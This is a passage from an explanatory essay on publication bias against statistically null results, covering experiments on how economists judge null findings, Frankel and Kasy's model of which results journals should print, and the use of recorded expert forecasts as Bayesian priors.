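The penalty was similar for students and editors. It lowers the chance of publication by about a quarter, which by itself is a mild filter. If null results were three quarters as likely to appear as significant ones, the ratio in the repeated-question case would be only 5.9. Much of the stronger filter that Andrews and Kasy estimate may therefore arise before submission, although the low response rate and the hypothetical studies make the comparison rough.

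Some economists also saw a forecast attributed to experts. In the college example, the average forecast was either 5.7 points or 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 3.2. When the experts had predicted a large effect, a null result lowered the economists' estimate of the chance of publication by a further 6.3 points (1.1 to 11.4). This is evidence against the idea, which Chopra and colleagues had considered, that economists think journals reward surprise.

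The article describes the penalty as "unchanged" when the experts had predicted almost no effect, which is the misreading Altman and Bland complained about. The change was non-significant, but its interval ran from a penalty 6.7 points larger to one 3.0 points smaller. The penalty was also a non-significant 3.7 points larger when the descriptions gave p-values instead of standard errors, with an interval from 0.6 points smaller to 7.9 points larger (p = 0.09). This moderately favours the view that p-values increase the penalty.

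Chopra and colleagues grant that a Bayesian who expects an effect should be suspicious of a study that finds none. For example, a reader might start with a 30% chance that the college study could not have detected any effect, and use the experts' forecast as a prior. After the null result, that chance rises to 51% if the experts predicted 5.7 points, and to 38% if they predicted 0.2. The economists' quality ratings did not clearly follow this pattern, but the interval for the effect of the high forecast on those ratings ran from −0.41 to 0.24 standard deviations, which is too wide to rule out that the economists were reasoning this way.

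A second experiment gives better evidence of a bias. Ninety-five doctoral students and early-career researchers read the same kind of descriptions and rated how precisely each study had estimated its main result. They rated the null results 1.27 standard deviations lower, although the standard errors were identical. Chopra and colleagues conclude that researchers use significance as a shortcut for judging precision. Some participants may instead have understood "precisely estimated" to mean precise relative to the size of the estimate, in which case 1.1 with a standard error of 2.9 is indeed less precise than 6.6 with the same error. Either way, they would have misjudged how much they could learn about the true effect from the null result.

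### Which null results are worth printing?

If readers have limited attention, printing everything may not be the best policy. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, ask what a journal should do if it cares only about helping the public make good decisions. In their model, the public acts on its prior unless a journal prints a study, and each printed study has a cost c, such as the attention it takes from others. When the public is choosing a quantity, such as a tax rate, and has a normal prior, the journal should print a result if

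|estimate − prior mean| ≥ (1 + SE² / σ²) × √c

where σ is the prior's standard deviation. This is the same as printing every result that moves the expected effect by at least √c. The comparison is with what people expected, so zero has no special role. For the reader who expected tutoring to raise scores by 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.20, Study A moves the expected effect by 0.14, Study C by 0.075 and Study B by 0.025. If √c is 0.10, the journal should print only Study A. It should reject an equally precise study with an estimate of 0.20, although the z-value would be 4, because that study would only confirm what the reader already thought.

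For a yes-or-no decision, the journal should print only results that would change the decision. If the district would not buy tutoring by default, those are results favourable enough to persuade it to buy. If it already plans to buy, the journal should print a precise null result but not a favourable one.

Frankel and Kasy also prove that this policy biases published estimates, which are unbiased only if the chance of publication does not depend on the estimate. If journals printed only significant results and the true effect were zero, no published 95% interval would contain the truth. Readers would also have to update when they found no published study. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody has run a study with 80% power, and null results are a tenth as likely to be published as significant ones. Someone who finds nothing in print should lower their belief in the effect from 50% to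 39%. Readers can keep their prior when they see nothing only if journals ignore results when deciding what to publish. The best policy of that kind is to publish the most precise studies.

Publishing a precise null result is more valuable when more evidence is coming. Suppose the district already expects a gain of only 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Study A's estimate of 0.05 leaves that expectation unchanged, so in the basic model there is no reason to publish it. But suppose a later study of 100 pupils estimates a gain of 0.45. If Study A was never published, the district's expected gain rises to 0.25 and it buys the programme. If the district has read Study A, its expected gain rises only to 0.07. Frankel and Kasy show that publishing the null result gives the most valuable protection against such mistakes when the later evidence is neither very precise nor very noisy. Very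 precise evidence would correct the mistake anyway, and very noisy evidence would hardly change anyone's expectations.

The model leaves out much of what worries reformers, including researchers who adjust their analyses to get published. Frankel told the American Economic Association that the main message to reformers was to be careful, since highlighting surprising results helps if someone must choose which results readers see. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands* (Kasy, 2021) considers a system in which different outlets serve different purposes, so that no single journal would have to both select striking results and provide an unbiased record.

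### Forecasts recorded before the results

All of these rules depend on what people believed before the study, which hardly anybody writes down. In the Oregon debate, both sides argued about what supporters of Medicaid had predicted. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) argue in *Predict science to improve science* that researchers should routinely collect forecasts, because people judge a new result by how surprising it is but have no systematic record of earlier views. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects such forecasts, quotes one researcher who says they help when people respond to a small or zero effect by claiming they never thought the treatment would work.

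A reader can use a forecast as the prior. If the prior is the experts' forecast of 5.7 points, with a standard deviation of 3.2, the null result in the college aid example lowers the expected effect to 3.2 points. If the prior is the forecast of 0.2, the same null result raises the expected effect to 0.7.

Forecasts need correcting before they are used as a prior. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted the actual effects quite well, but forecasters overestimated effects on average. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. A reader should therefore move the prior some way towards zero and give little weight to a forecaster's confidence. The spread between forecasters is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty,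 since experts can agree and all be wrong. The way forecasts are collected matters less, but in a trial with three studies, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, found that a slider with a wider range led to higher forecasts.

Forecasts may not help null results get published. In the experiment by Chopra and colleagues, economists were more pessimistic about a null result's chances of publication when a large effect had been forecast, although by Frankel and Kasy's rule such a result is among the most useful to publish. Journals can avoid this by accepting studies before the results exist, as they do with Registered Reports. Publication then no longer depends on the result, and a null result at 80% power has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 however many times researchers have tested the question, as long as the reader counts every study.
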